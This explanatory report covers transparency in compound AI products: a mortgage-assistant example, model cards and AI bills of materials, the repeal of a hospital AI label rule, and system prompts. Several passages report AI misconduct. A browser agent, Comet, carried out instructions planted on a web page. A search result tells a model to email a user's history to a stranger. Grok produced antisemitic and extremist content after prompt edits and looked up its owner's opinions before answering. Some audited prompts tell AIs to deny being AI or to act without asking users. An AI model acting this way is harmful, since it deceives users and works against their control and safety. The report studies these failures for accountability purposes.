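# Transparency in AI products built from several components: what users and auditors need to see

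## The parts of an AI product and what transparency means

In this report, architectural transparency is the ability to find out which components of an AI product produced an output, how they were configured, and what inputs they used. The term has no settled definition, and writers on AI use "transparency" alone to mean several other things. Architectural transparency matters because most AI products now contain much more than a model. A chatbot built on a large language model (a program trained on text to predict what comes next) usually also has a company's standing instructions to the model, a search over documents, some connected software such as a calculator, and filters on inputs and outputs. Any of these can change the answer, so knowing only the model's name does little to explain why a chatbot gave wrong information.

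Engineers call such a product a compound AI system. In *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) defined it as a system that tackles AI tasks "using multiple interacting components", as opposed to a statistical model alone. They give several reasons for building products this way. A model's knowledge stops at its training data, so developers attach a search engine to supply current facts. Developers can't guarantee that a model will never produce a certain kind of output, but they can filter what it produces. Adding a component is also often cheaper than training a better model. In early 2024, their colleagues at the software company Databricks found that 60% of language-model applications used some form of retrieval, which searches documents and passes the results to the model. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025), a survey, lists "multi-agent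 systems" and "language model pipelines" among the terms that people use interchangeably with "compound AI systems".

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini: the public chat product, and the API, which lets other software call the model with less built around it. On identical test questions, accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. On one commonsense reasoning test, GPT 5.4 Thinking got 94% right through the API and 75% in the chat product. The researchers had switched off personalisation and, where they could, web search. Adding publicly circulating copies of the hidden instructions to the API calls barely changed the gap. The researchers couldn't confirm that both routes used the same version of the model, so some of the gap may come from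 a difference between models.

Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked chatbots to rate, from 0 to 100, the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim about genetics that mainstream biologists reject. Around the start of November 2025, the web version of xAI's Grok 4 gave ratings anywhere from 10 to 92. Two weeks later its ratings had settled between 70 and 75, while the average through the API stayed at 24.8. xAI published no explanation. The company's founder, Elon Musk, reposted a claim that it had updated Grok's system prompts (the standing instructions), which may fully explain the change. But a sibling model, Grok 4 Fast, gave a rating of exactly 70 through the API later that month, so the website could equally have started sending questions to a different model. Outsiders can't tell from the ratings alone which explanation is correct.

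### One question through a mortgage assistant

Take a hypothetical bank that offers its customers a mortgage assistant. The bank rents the language model from another company, buys an input filter from a security firm and builds the rest itself. A customer types that she earns £48,000 a year and pays £300 a month on a car loan, and asks how much she could borrow. The bank's rule (invented for the example) is to subtract a year of debt payments from annual income and multiply by 4.5:

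(48,000 − 12 × 300) × 4.5 = 199,800

So the assistant ought to answer £199,800. Her question passes through eight steps on the way.

| Step | What it does | What could change the answer | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Removes account numbers, blocks abuse | It deletes "£300 a month" as sensitive data | The security firm builds it; the bank sets how strict it is |
| System prompt | Gives the model the bank's standing instructions | A line tells the model to quote cautious figures | The bank, within the model company's own rules |
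| Router | Chooses which model handles the question | A small, cheap model gets a question it can't handle | The bank, and perhaps the model company behind the model's name |
| Retrieval | Finds passages in the bank's lending policies | The search returns last year's policy, with a multiple of 4 | The bank |
| Model | Reads all this, asks for a calculation, then writes the reply | A new version behind the same name reads the question differently | The model company; the bank picks the model and some settings |
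| Tool call | Sends the figures to an affordability calculator | The request leaves out the loan, or the calculator has a bug | The model writes the request; the bank owns the calculator |
| Output filter | Checks the draft for promises and regulated advice | It swaps the figure for "please speak to an adviser" | The bank; the model company may run another |
| Display | Shows the reply in the bank's phone app | The app cuts off the warning under the figure | The bank |

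Suppose the customer sees £216,000. That is 48,000 × 4.5, so the car loan was left out of the calculation. The input filter may have deleted it, or the model may have omitted it from the request to the calculator. Different companies made those two parts, and the customer's screen looks the same either way. To find out which part failed, the bank needs to see the text that reached the model and the numbers that reached the calculator. An answer of £177,600 (44,400 × 4) would instead suggest that the old policy was used, and £214,650 would mean that the calculator treated £300 as a yearly payment. The bank can guess at causes from the final figure, but it has to look at the steps in between to confirm any of them.

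Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, sort components' effects on an answer into five types. A component can add information or abilities (retrieval and the calculator here), alter the model's behavior (the system prompt), bring in facts about the individual user, remove material (the filters), or change the presentation. They also warn that these effects blend, so a fault may come from a combination of components rather than any single one. The mortgage assistant could easily fail this way. The system prompt tells the model to state the figure before the warning, and the app shows only the first two lines on a small screen. Each choice is reasonable, but together they leave the customer with a figure and no warning.

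### Who wants to know, and what for

The customer is the *user*, and she wants to know whether the answer is good enough for her to make an offer on a house. Her husband, a joint applicant who has never opened the app, is an *affected person*. If the bank later turns the couple down because of a wrong figure, he will want to contest the decision. The OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, one of the intergovernmental organisation's principles for AI, covers people in his position by calling for information that lets those "adversely affected by an AI system" challenge its output. The bank is the *deployer*, which puts the system to use, and the company that supplies the model is the *provider*. Each wants to fix any fault that is its responsibility. An *auditor* is anyone outside the team running the system who checks it, including a regulator or an incident investigator.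 The auditor wants to know how many customers got a wrong figure and who was responsible.

One company can hold two of these roles, as when a provider sells its own chatbot to the public. The labels also vary between documents, so it helps to check their definitions before comparing them. *Information Flow* (2024), part of a report on AI accountability by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, quotes an industry guide in which a deployer is "sometimes also called a provider".

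Neumann and Singh observe that each party can generally see and control only the parts of the system it manages. NTIA points out that a deployer may not know enough about a system to use it properly, and that a developer may describe its product's limits wrongly if it doesn't know how customers use it. For example, the bank can't inspect the provider's model, and the provider has probably never read the bank's lending policy.

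Builders disagree about what to show. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people at one large technology company who had built tools out of several cooperating AI agents. One wanted users to know what a tool can't do. Another thought it was too early for transparency aimed at users, and wanted developers to see the inner workings so that they could debug them. This is a small sample from a single firm. A broader survey suggests that the disagreement is less about what transparency is for than about how well current practice provides it. For *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 400 users, builders and policymakers and found that all three groups mainly wanted accuracy and privacy. But 53% of builders said current practice reflected their needs very well, compared with 28% of users.

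Giving everyone all the information would not close that gap. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) argue that too much information, or the wrong kind, can hide a process as effectively as secrecy does. They want information to be accurate, proportionate, and both relevant and comprehensible to the person who needs the account. A file of calculator inputs would suit the auditor, but the customer would do better with one line listing the income and debts the assistant used, because she would spot the missing loan at once.

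### What happened, how and why

*Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (2023) treats "transparency" as a suitcase word, a term that people use with many meanings. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework that the US standards institute is now revising, usefully separates transparency from two related terms. Transparency covers "what happened" in the system, explainability covers "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability covers "why", including what the result means to the user. Researchers often use "interpretability" differently, for the study of the patterns of numbers inside a model that represent ideas and drive its output.

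For the customer who saw £216,000, transparency about the system would mean a record of which filter ran, which policy the search returned, and which numbers reached the calculator. An explanation of the decision might be "this is 4.5 times your annual income". That is true, and many people would accept it, but it doesn't show that a loan was left out. Studying the model's internals would mean examining how it represented her debts.

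A record of the path and a study of the model don't substitute for one another. If the input filter deleted the loan, studying the model won't reveal the fault, because the model worked correctly with what it received. If the model received the loan and failed to pass it on, the record shows where the figure vanished but not why, so somebody has to test or study the model itself. It makes sense to begin with the path, since it shows which component to examine more closely. Publishing the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, would help only with that closer examination. Neumann and Singh note that the software around an open model can stay closed.

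Cobbe and colleagues made a similar case before today's chatbots existed, writing about automated decisions on matters such as credit and welfare. They argue that problems with a decision often start outside the model, in the purpose someone gave it or the assumptions behind its use. They borrow from English administrative law, under which courts reviewing an official's decision mostly ask whether the process was proper, and officials have no general duty to give reasons. The comparison is useful but limited, because a court can at least question an official about an incomplete record, but the steps behind a chatbot's answer may be lost if nobody arranged to record them.

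### What was built, what ran and who approved it

Auditors run into difficulty when they have only one kind of record of a process. *Design-time information* describes what the companies built. For instance, the bank's plan may state that the assistant searches only current lending policies. *Runtime information* describes what happened for one answer, for instance that the search returned last year's policy at 14:02. Engineers keep this information in a trace, a linked and time-stamped record of each step. *Organisational information* describes people's decisions, including who approved the 4.5 multiple, who tested the filter, and who left the old policies in the collection.

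An auditor who saw only the plan would conclude that the old policy could not have reached the customer. The trace shows that it did, but not whether this was a mistake or a shortcut that a manager had approved. Cobbe and colleagues want records from the decision to commission a system through to any later investigation. They also describe "unwitting opacity", where staff fail to record the organisational side because they don't think to, not because they want to keep it secret.

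Architectural transparency draws mainly on design-time and runtime information, since it asks about components, configuration and inputs. Finding out who approved them also requires organisational records. It doesn't include publishing source code, and the OECD likewise holds that transparency generally doesn't extend that far. The term "component" is awkward because what counts as one can depend on the observer's access. Neumann and Singh give the example of a content-moderation service, which looks like a single part to an outside auditor but like a model, several filters and a review queue to someone with inside access. The bank's rented model raises the same problem. Even if the bank records every step on its own side, its entry may show only a question sent and a reply received, when the provider may have rerouted the question, filtered it or changed the model's version in between. If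 a component is any part that can change an output, all of that counts, and the bank can't supply that information without the provider's help.

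## Documents that describe a product before it is used

While the bank plans its mortgage assistant, it has to rely on its suppliers' documents about the model it rents and the filter it buys. These documents contain design-time information. Since 2018, researchers and companies have developed formats for describing datasets, models and, more recently, whole products.

### From datasheets to system cards

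In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the datasheet, in which the makers of a dataset answer questions about why they collected it, what it contains, how they cleaned it and which uses to avoid. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card the same year. It describes a trained model's intended uses and gives its test results, broken down by group where possible, because a model with good average accuracy can still fail often for some people. IBM researchers also proposed the FactSheet in 2018, modeling it on the declarations manufacturers make that a product meets a standard. A FactSheet covers the whole AI service that a customer buys, which can contain several models.

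Many developers now publish model cards, but their documentation is often incomplete. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) at the software company Red Hat report incomplete documentation in more than half of the repositories on Hugging Face, a model-sharing website that held over 1.7 million models by mid-2025. They argue that even a complete model card tells a buyer too little, because the buyer's risk depends on the system around the model.

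A system card describes a released AI system, including its tests, safeguards and known limits. Sidhpurwala and colleagues credit Meta with formalising the idea, and sort the usual contents into four categories: the system's purpose, details of its model and data, test results, and known weaknesses. Companies use the name for different kinds of documents. Meta's 22 system cards explain to ordinary readers how Facebook and Instagram rank posts and search results. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.1 concentrate on capabilities and safety tests. Anthropic also published a card for Claude Fable 5 in 2026. Microsoft publishes much the same information under the name "Transparency Notes", while Google mostly writes model cards.

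The bank can't learn much from a document's title. It needs to check whether the supplier tested the model alone or together with its instructions, tools and filters.

### A parts list for the mortgage assistant

Most cards are written in prose, which makes them hard to search or compare automatically. A component inventory is a structured list that software can read. Engineers call such a list a software bill of materials, and an AI bill of materials also covers models and datasets.

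Two standards are in common use. SPDX 3.0, which the Linux Foundation released in 2024, has an AI profile with fields for a model's type, training, known limitations, performance measures and safety risk. It stores each connection between two parts as a separate entry, such as a model being "trained on" a particular dataset. CycloneDX, from the security non-profit OWASP, has included machine-learning models since 2023. Its users can attach a model card to a model's entry, list outside services with their providers, and name the earlier model that a new one is based on. Both standards can also store a file's fingerprint, a short code that software calculates from the file and that changes if the file does.

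A short inventory for the bank's assistant might look like this. The names and version numbers are invented.

| Component | Supplier | Version on 1 March | Fingerprint | Takes input from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Security firm | 3.2, strict setting | From the firm | Customer |
| System prompt | Bank | 14 | Yes | None |
| Router | Bank | 2.1 | Yes | Input filter |
| Policy search | Bank | March 2026 policies | Yes, for every file | Router |
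| Language model | Model company | "Large", name only | None | Router, system prompt, policy search, calculator |
| Affordability calculator | Bank | 5.0 | Yes | Language model |
| Output filter | Bank | 1.8 | Yes | Language model |
| Phone app | Bank | 7.3 | Yes | Output filter |

If the security firm announces a flaw in version 3.2 of its filter, the bank can search its inventories for every product that uses that version. The last column shows the path that a question takes. The entry for the language model shows that the bank knows only the model's name.

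But the inventory can't show what happens when the parts work together. Suppose the filter's documentation correctly states that the strict setting removes payment details, and the calculator's correctly states that it treats a blank debt field as zero. Each component passes its own tests, but together they leave out the car loan and produce the £216,000 answer, which is £16,200 too much. Neither document mentions this fault because neither team tested its component with the other. Eight components make 28 possible pairs, and some faults occur only when three components interact. To find these faults, the bank has to test the assembled assistant with realistic questions.

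The same problem affects real products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes Comet, a browser from Perplexity that can carry out tasks on websites for its user. In 2025, security researchers showed that Comet could treat text on a malicious web page as a command and carry it out. Comet is supposed to both read pages and follow instructions, and the danger comes from combining the two, so a document about the underlying model would be unlikely to reveal it. Yet Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation of Comet itself.

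They also point out that when a business builds its own agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with limited supervision) on another company's platform, it isn't obvious who could write a full system card for the agent. The platform company can't anticipate every use, and the business, like the bank, can't inspect the model. In the mortgage example, only the bank could test the whole assistant, but it would still need its suppliers' help to explain some of the failures.

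### How much companies disclose

Staufer and colleagues measured how much the public could find out about 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. They tried to fill in 45 fields for each agent from websites, documentation and published papers, and gave the companies four weeks to correct mistakes. They found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields (17%). The share was much higher for safety, at 135 of 240 fields (56%).

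The figure was 44% for chat products and 66% for the business platforms that a bank would be most likely to buy. Only four of the 30 agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (A case study in the same paper counts only two.) The companies disclosed no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the agents.

The index is good evidence that outsiders lack information, but weaker evidence of how carefully companies work. An empty field doesn't prove that a company ran no tests, since it may have kept the results private or shared them only with customers, and just four companies sent substantive comments. Completed entries are also limited evidence, because the researchers didn't test the products and the average entry was 14 words long.

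*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies that develop models on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The 2025 average is lower than the 2024 average of 58, but the two aren't directly comparable because the researchers changed many of the indicators in 2025 and scored several companies for the first time. There is some firmer evidence of companies becoming less open. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but withheld them in 2025. The scores also depend on effort, since companies that prepared their own reports for the index did considerably better than those whose information the researchers had to gather.

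A high total wouldn't necessarily help the bank. Of the 100 indicators, 34 concern the data, computing power and other resources used to build the model. Far fewer concern the configuration customers use. They include whether a company discloses its system prompt, keeps a public log of changes, and states whether it serves a compressed version of the model, which is cheaper to run. Releasing a model's weights doesn't guarantee openness about everything else. Wan and colleagues found that two developers of open models, IBM and AI21 Labs, averaged 81, but three more influential ones, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30.

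One indicator is whether a company names the models its own model derives from. One case shows why customers might care. Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reported that the launch post gave the model's price and test scores but did not name its base, Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

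A developer discovered the omission within hours. According to VentureBeat, he routed the tool's network traffic through his own computer and found a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5". Cursor confirmed the connection, and its co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss". The company's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor trained Kimi K2.5 further.

Nothing suggests that Cursor took the model without permission. Moonshot said that Cursor used it under an authorised commercial arrangement, and a Cursor executive said that about three quarters of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into Cursor's own training. Still, a customer with rules about where its software comes from would have wanted to know that Composer 2 was built on Moonshot's model, and one line in an inventory would have been enough. Customers can't rely on finding out the way they did here,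 because VentureBeat reports that the previous version of Composer had blocked this kind of inspection and that Cursor quickly blocked it again. Cursor has since changed its practice and names Kimi K2.5 in its own announcement of Composer 2.5.

### A required label for hospital software

Companies could choose whether to publish almost everything described so far. The United States has tried requiring disclosure in one area, the software that hospitals use for patient records. Some of these programs include predictive tools, such as alerts for possible sepsis. Since January 2025, a federal certification scheme has required software developers to supply 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of them, including who developed and funded the tool, its intended and out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of its training and test data.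 Users had to be able to open a plain-language version from the screen.

The agency in charge, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), then proposed removing 34 of the scheme's 60 certification criteria and dropping the AI "model card" requirements, in a proposed rule titled *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The final rule of October 2026 removes only 14 criteria but still drops the model card requirements, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO, gives the effective date as 28 December 2026, so the old duty was still in force in early December.

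Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the final rule, gives the agency's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the model cards during patient care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the medical-device regulator and anti-discrimination rules. The law firm Reed Smith, writing about the proposal, noted that the agency had also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The government expects savings of $1.55 billion from all the changes in the rule, not just the change to model cards.

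A large majority of public commenters wanted to keep the model cards. In a letter to the agency, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the source attributes to a nutrition label. Other commenters argued that the label's real readers were the hospital teams that buy software and check its safety. Nonalgorithmic adds that many of these tools fall outside the device regulator's review, and that hospitals that want the information will now have to demand it in their contracts.

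The agency's evidence shows that few clinicians read about a tool's training data, which isn't surprising, since a doctor on a night shift has little reason to. It doesn't show whether purchasing teams, who can reject a tool, used the same information. The agency could reasonably have stopped requiring developers to show clinicians the label and instead required them to give it to hospitals before a sale. Large hospitals may get most of this information by contract anyway, but small ones have less bargaining power.

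Even a complete label would have left out what a tool does once people start using it. Nonalgorithmic gives an example from a Medicare trial in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and human reviewers then approved more than half of the rest, bringing the total to 84%. The public learned this only after the trial began, from operational records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained through a lawsuit.

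### When the product changes and the document doesn't

A document that a hospital or bank reads before launch describes the product as its makers intended it or, at best, as they tested it. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviews 122 studies of accountability for systems based on language models and treats later changes as a basic difficulty. Providers update a model's weights, safeguards and system prompts after release, while the companies using the model change their instructions and document collections. The system a regulator inspects may therefore be different a week later.

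An inventory of many components goes out of date much faster than any single entry in it. Suppose that each of the mortgage assistant's eight components has a 10% chance of changing in any month, independently of the others. The chance that the whole inventory is still correct is about 43% (0.9⁸) after one month and about 8% after three. The real rates will differ, and some changes won't matter to customers.

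Some changes are also hard to notice. An employee who copies last year's lending policies back into the search collection may not realize that this changes the product, and so may not update the document. If the bank's entry for the model uses a moving alias, a name that stays the same when the version behind it changes, the entry will still look correct after it is out of date.

Chaturvedi and colleagues respond with a framework of four layers: where the model and data came from, how the application works, who oversees it, and how people obtain redress. Continuous monitoring applies to all four. This is a sensible way to assign responsibilities, and it treats documents as one safeguard among several. However, the researchers describe the framework as an unvalidated synthesis of the literature. They also found that most studies argue for accountability measures without testing how well they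 work. There is therefore little direct evidence of how much harm better documents would prevent.

### Cards that software can read and update

Several researchers want to replace the static document with one that is updated as the product changes. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose a Hazard-Aware System Card, which keeps a running record of a system's security and safety problems and their fixes. Each safety hazard would get a standard identifier, just as security teams already give software vulnerabilities public numbers so that everyone can tell they are discussing the same flaw.

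Shared hazard identifiers would work well alongside an inventory. Suppose another bank discovers that filter 3.2 deletes loan payments. The security firm publishes a hazard identifier, and the mortgage team's software matches it to the inventory and raises an alarm the same day. Without the identifier, the team might learn of the fault only from its own customers. But the system depends on somebody noticing and reporting the hazard. It wouldn't catch the old policies in the search collection, because only one bank made that mistake and no supplier would issue a warning about it.

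*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes giving each deployed agent a card, which is a file of rules for that agent. Each rule specifies who is acting, the action, what it affects, the condition that applies, and whether to allow the action, deny it or refer it to a person. The card also sets out which events to log and how long to keep the logs. Other sections link the rules to outside requirements, such as the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act demands for high-risk systems. Every card has a version number and can have an expiry date, and an exception to a rule needs a named approver and a time limit.

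For the mortgage assistant, one rule could be that if the debt field is blank, the assistant must pass the question to an employee before quoting a figure. This would have stopped the £216,000 answer even if nobody knew which component lost the loan. However, customers with no debts would also have to wait for an employee unless the form recorded a zero for them.

Mavračić wants the cards to prevent "policy drift", in which the running system departs from its documented rules. His proposal includes a validator, a program that checks each card for errors. It would reject a card that requires staff to review logs every 90 days but allows them to delete logs after 30. This check is useful, but it only compares parts of the card with each other, so a card can pass every test while the bank runs an older configuration or the model fails to follow a rule.

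To prevent drift, the bank needs a separate program that reads the card and blocks forbidden actions as they happen. Mavračić's design allows for this, which is its most important feature. If the bank only showed the card to the model, the card would be another set of instructions that the model might not follow. The enforcement program would also be a component, so it would need its own line in the inventory.

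Machine-readable cards make it easier to keep a description current, but they don't guarantee that it matches what is running. The bank could make a mismatch less likely by generating the inventory from the live system. Each time someone changed a component, software would calculate new fingerprints, save a new dated version of the inventory and keep the old ones. If the assistant attached the inventory's version number to every answer, an auditor could look up which prompt, policies and calculator were in place when the customer asked her question.

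A fingerprint of the collection would expose the employee's restoration of last year's policies, since it would change whether or not he told anyone. This wouldn't work for the language model, because the bank has no model file to fingerprint and can only record the name and version that the model company reports.

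## System prompts and other hidden instructions

The inventory for the mortgage assistant lists the system prompt's version number and fingerprint, but a reader needs the prompt's text to know what the instructions are. Most companies keep that text private.

### How instructions reach the model

When the customer asks how much she could borrow, the bank's software starts with the system prompt and adds her question and the passages from the lending policies, with markers separating the pieces. The model receives all of this as one long text. The system prompt could be as short as "use the calculator for every figure and quote cautious amounts", though general chatbots often have system prompts hundreds of lines long.

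Instructions from different sources can conflict, so providers train their models to follow an order of authority called the instruction hierarchy. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) describes its levels. The provider's basic rules come first, and neither deployers nor users can override them. The deployer's system prompt comes next, then the user's messages. Text from tools and web pages has the least authority. In one example the paper reproduces, a search for a basketball score returns a page containing an instruction to email the user's conversation history to a stranger. The model should report the score and ignore the instruction.

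So the bank's instruction to quote cautious amounts outranks a customer's request for the highest possible figure, and a provider's rule against helping with fraud outranks anything the bank writes. But models learn this order in training and don't always follow it. Neumann and colleagues cite research in which models failed to follow their system prompts consistently, particularly in long conversations or when the instructions were complex.

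Anyone with access to a system prompt can change it in a minute, whereas retraining a model is slow and expensive. The software sends the prompt with every request, so any change applies to the next customer's question. For example, Neumann and colleagues report that within months, the creative writing instructions in Anthropic's system prompts for Claude went from allowing some sexual or violent themes to ruling out graphic content entirely.

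Besides the system prompt, the model receives hidden descriptions of the tools it can use, which can be longer than the prompt. One unofficial copy of the Claude Opus 4.6 prompt has 102,000 characters, and another that includes the full tool descriptions has 237,000. A provider can also add text, sometimes as a safeguard. xAI has published prefixes that it inserts ahead of requests from businesses using Grok through the API. The mortgage assistant's provider could add such text without the bank knowing.

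Some of the provider's rules may never appear as text in the request, because the model learned them in training, so it helps to have both the prompt and the provider's general description of how its models should behave. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on safety, has a separate indicator for each.

### Grok in May and July 2025

xAI's Grok answers questions on the social network X, where users can bring it into a public conversation. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone edited the prompt for this version of Grok. It began bringing up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, as NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) recalls. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes the company's statement, which called the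 edit unauthorised and promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and each change has a date.

According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025), a similar incident had occurred in February, when Grok briefly censored sources that discussed Elon Musk and Donald Trump spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee's unapproved edit.

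The public repository was about two months old when Grok started praising Hitler on 8 July. These are the main changes around that date:

| Date (2025) | Change to Grok's instructions | In the public repository? |
|---|---|---|
| By 7 July | New lines: assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, and don't avoid "politically incorrect" claims that have good support | Yes |
| 7 July, about 11 p.m. Pacific | A software update brings back old instructions, including one about not being afraid to offend people | No |
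| 9 July | xAI deletes the "politically incorrect" line | Yes |
| 12 July | xAI adds a reworded permission to be politically incorrect | Yes |
| 15 July | xAI deletes a line about dry humor and vulgarity, and adds one requiring independent analysis rather than the views of Musk or xAI | Yes |

People who consulted the repository that week suspected the "politically incorrect" line. On 12 July xAI gave a different explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. The company had tested the instructions and traced the behavior to three lines restored by the software update, which was live for 16 hours. One was the line about not being afraid to offend. The others were instructions to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering and to reply "just like a human". xAI said these lines led Grok to join in when a thread was full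 of hateful posts.

In his weblog posts from that week, the programmer Willison (2026) at first blamed the published lines. After xAI's statement, he checked the repository's history and found that the text xAI blamed had never been there, because the company updated the public copy by hand. If xAI's account is right, the repository showed outsiders real instructions but led them to blame the wrong ones. Outsiders still can't confirm that account because they have only xAI's description of its tests. Willison suggested that xAI publish each prompt automatically when it goes live, which would have made the missing text public if the automatic copy included text from every part of the software.

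The prompt may also be only part of the cause. Willison quotes another programmer, Ian Bicking, who doubted that a small prompt edit could make other companies' models produce racist and pro-Nazi text. On this view, xAI's training had already made Grok unusually susceptible to such an edit.

In a second problem that July, the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions about controversial subjects. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* notes that the model's system prompt didn't tell it to. According to xAI, the model reasoned that it had no opinion of its own and so looked for its maker's. The company fixed this by adding the line about independent analysis to the prompt, even though the prompt hadn't caused the problem.

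Testing can show how much xAI's edits to Grok's instructions changed its answers. The New York Times asked Grok questions from an ideology survey over time. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports that by 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions and to the left on about a third. Someone reading the new instructions might have predicted the shift to the right, but probably not the shift to the left.

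### What prompts contain and what users want to see

Neumann and colleagues collected 1,309 system prompts and sorted their contents into seven topics: the AI's role, its capabilities, its communication style, safety and legal compliance, technical operation, values, and the quality of answers. All seven appeared in prompts for both general products and narrow uses, such as a German tutor for beginners. Over 40% of the text segments in the narrow prompts defined the AI's role, compared with a little over 25% in the general ones.

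The topics are a useful guide to what a prompt can control, but their proportions don't represent the whole industry. Only 32 of the prompts came from official sources, and 1,107 came from a single public collection of custom chatbots.

The researchers then surveyed 109 people. Only 12% did not know that system prompts existed. After seeing real examples, 68% definitely wanted some transparency about them, and another 21% wanted it in certain situations, such as when the AI gives medical or financial advice. They most often wanted the information on first use (60%), when the system changes (55%) and in the settings (55%). For the format, 27% chose the complete prompt and 23% a summary. Summaries were more popular at the start of a conversation, and full prompts in the settings.

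Most also wanted some influence (79%), but only 8% wanted to edit the prompt freely. More wanted to set their own preferences (20%) or pick from ready-made options (15%). Some worried about how their changes would affect the answers, or that other people would switch off safeguards.

The survey's participants were English speakers who used AI heavily. Of these, 44% used it at least daily, and on average they rated their own knowledge of AI at 62 out of 100. The survey also measured what people said they wanted, which takes little effort to say. American clinicians rarely opened the AI model cards in their patient-record software, and chatbot users might ignore a published prompt in the same way. The survey is better evidence that people object to secrecy than that they would read a published prompt.

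### An audit of 88 prompts

*AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the instructions in commercial products serve the people who use them. It assesses prompts on eight dimensions: whether they make the AI open about being an AI, truthful, careful with private data, careful when it acts through tools, respectful of users' choices, firm with unsafe requests, protective of people at risk, and fair.

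An instruction scores +1 on a dimension if it protects users and −1 if it works against them. For example, "NEVER lie or make things up" scores +1 for truthfulness, while "NEVER say you are an AI language model or an assistant" scores −1 for openness. One instruction can score on several dimensions. The audit leaves out instructions that only make the product work.

A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, proposed the initial scores. Six trained people screened them, and three experts made the final decisions. All three experts had to agree on a score of −1, because a false accusation could harm a company's reputation. From the 3,249 instructions they reviewed, the researchers kept 2,420 scores, 2,346 positive and 74 negative.

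Almost every product (98.9%) had at least one protective instruction, but only 23.9% had one for each of the eight dimensions. In 34 products (38.6%), at least one instruction worked against users. These products averaged about two negative scores each, so the typical problem is a couple of bad lines in a mostly protective prompt. The most common of these instructions limited users' control, often by telling a coding assistant or agent to carry out its plan without asking first. The researchers set aside another 29 passages as borderline, including one that told the AI never to suggest ending a conversation.

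The prompts came from six public GitHub collections of leaked or openly published text, which limits the findings. Products whose prompts leak easily may be overrepresented, and the copies may be old or incomplete. The researchers searched for a second copy of each prompt in the other collections and found one for 50 of the 88 prompts, but only 22 of those pairs overlapped by more than 70%. Different dates and missing tool descriptions explain some of the mismatches. For the other 38 prompts, the researchers had to rely on the checks that the collections' maintainers said they had made.

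The 88 "products" also include successive versions of the same chatbot, among them six generations each from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, so the percentages describe a collection of prompts better than they describe the market.

Counting protective instructions can be misleading because the count ignores prompt length. Lin and colleagues take the rise in the average count, from 15.0 in 2024 to 38.4 in late 2025, as a sign of progress. But average prompt length grew faster over the same period, from about 9,000 characters to more than 30,000, so the number of protective instructions per 1,000 characters fell from roughly 1.7 to 1.3.

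A missing instruction doesn't prove that a product is unsafe, since the provider may have trained the model to refuse dangerous requests without one. The negative scores are more informative, because a company has little innocent reason to write an instruction such as "never say you are an AI". But only a test of the product would show whether the model obeys it.

### The case for secrecy

Companies give two main reasons for keeping prompts private. The first is security, since someone who knows the exact rules can look for ways around them. The second is that a prompt can take months to develop, and a competitor could copy it in seconds. In the survey by Neumann and colleagues, 73% of users considered security risks a valid argument against publication. Far fewer were concerned about protecting companies' brands.

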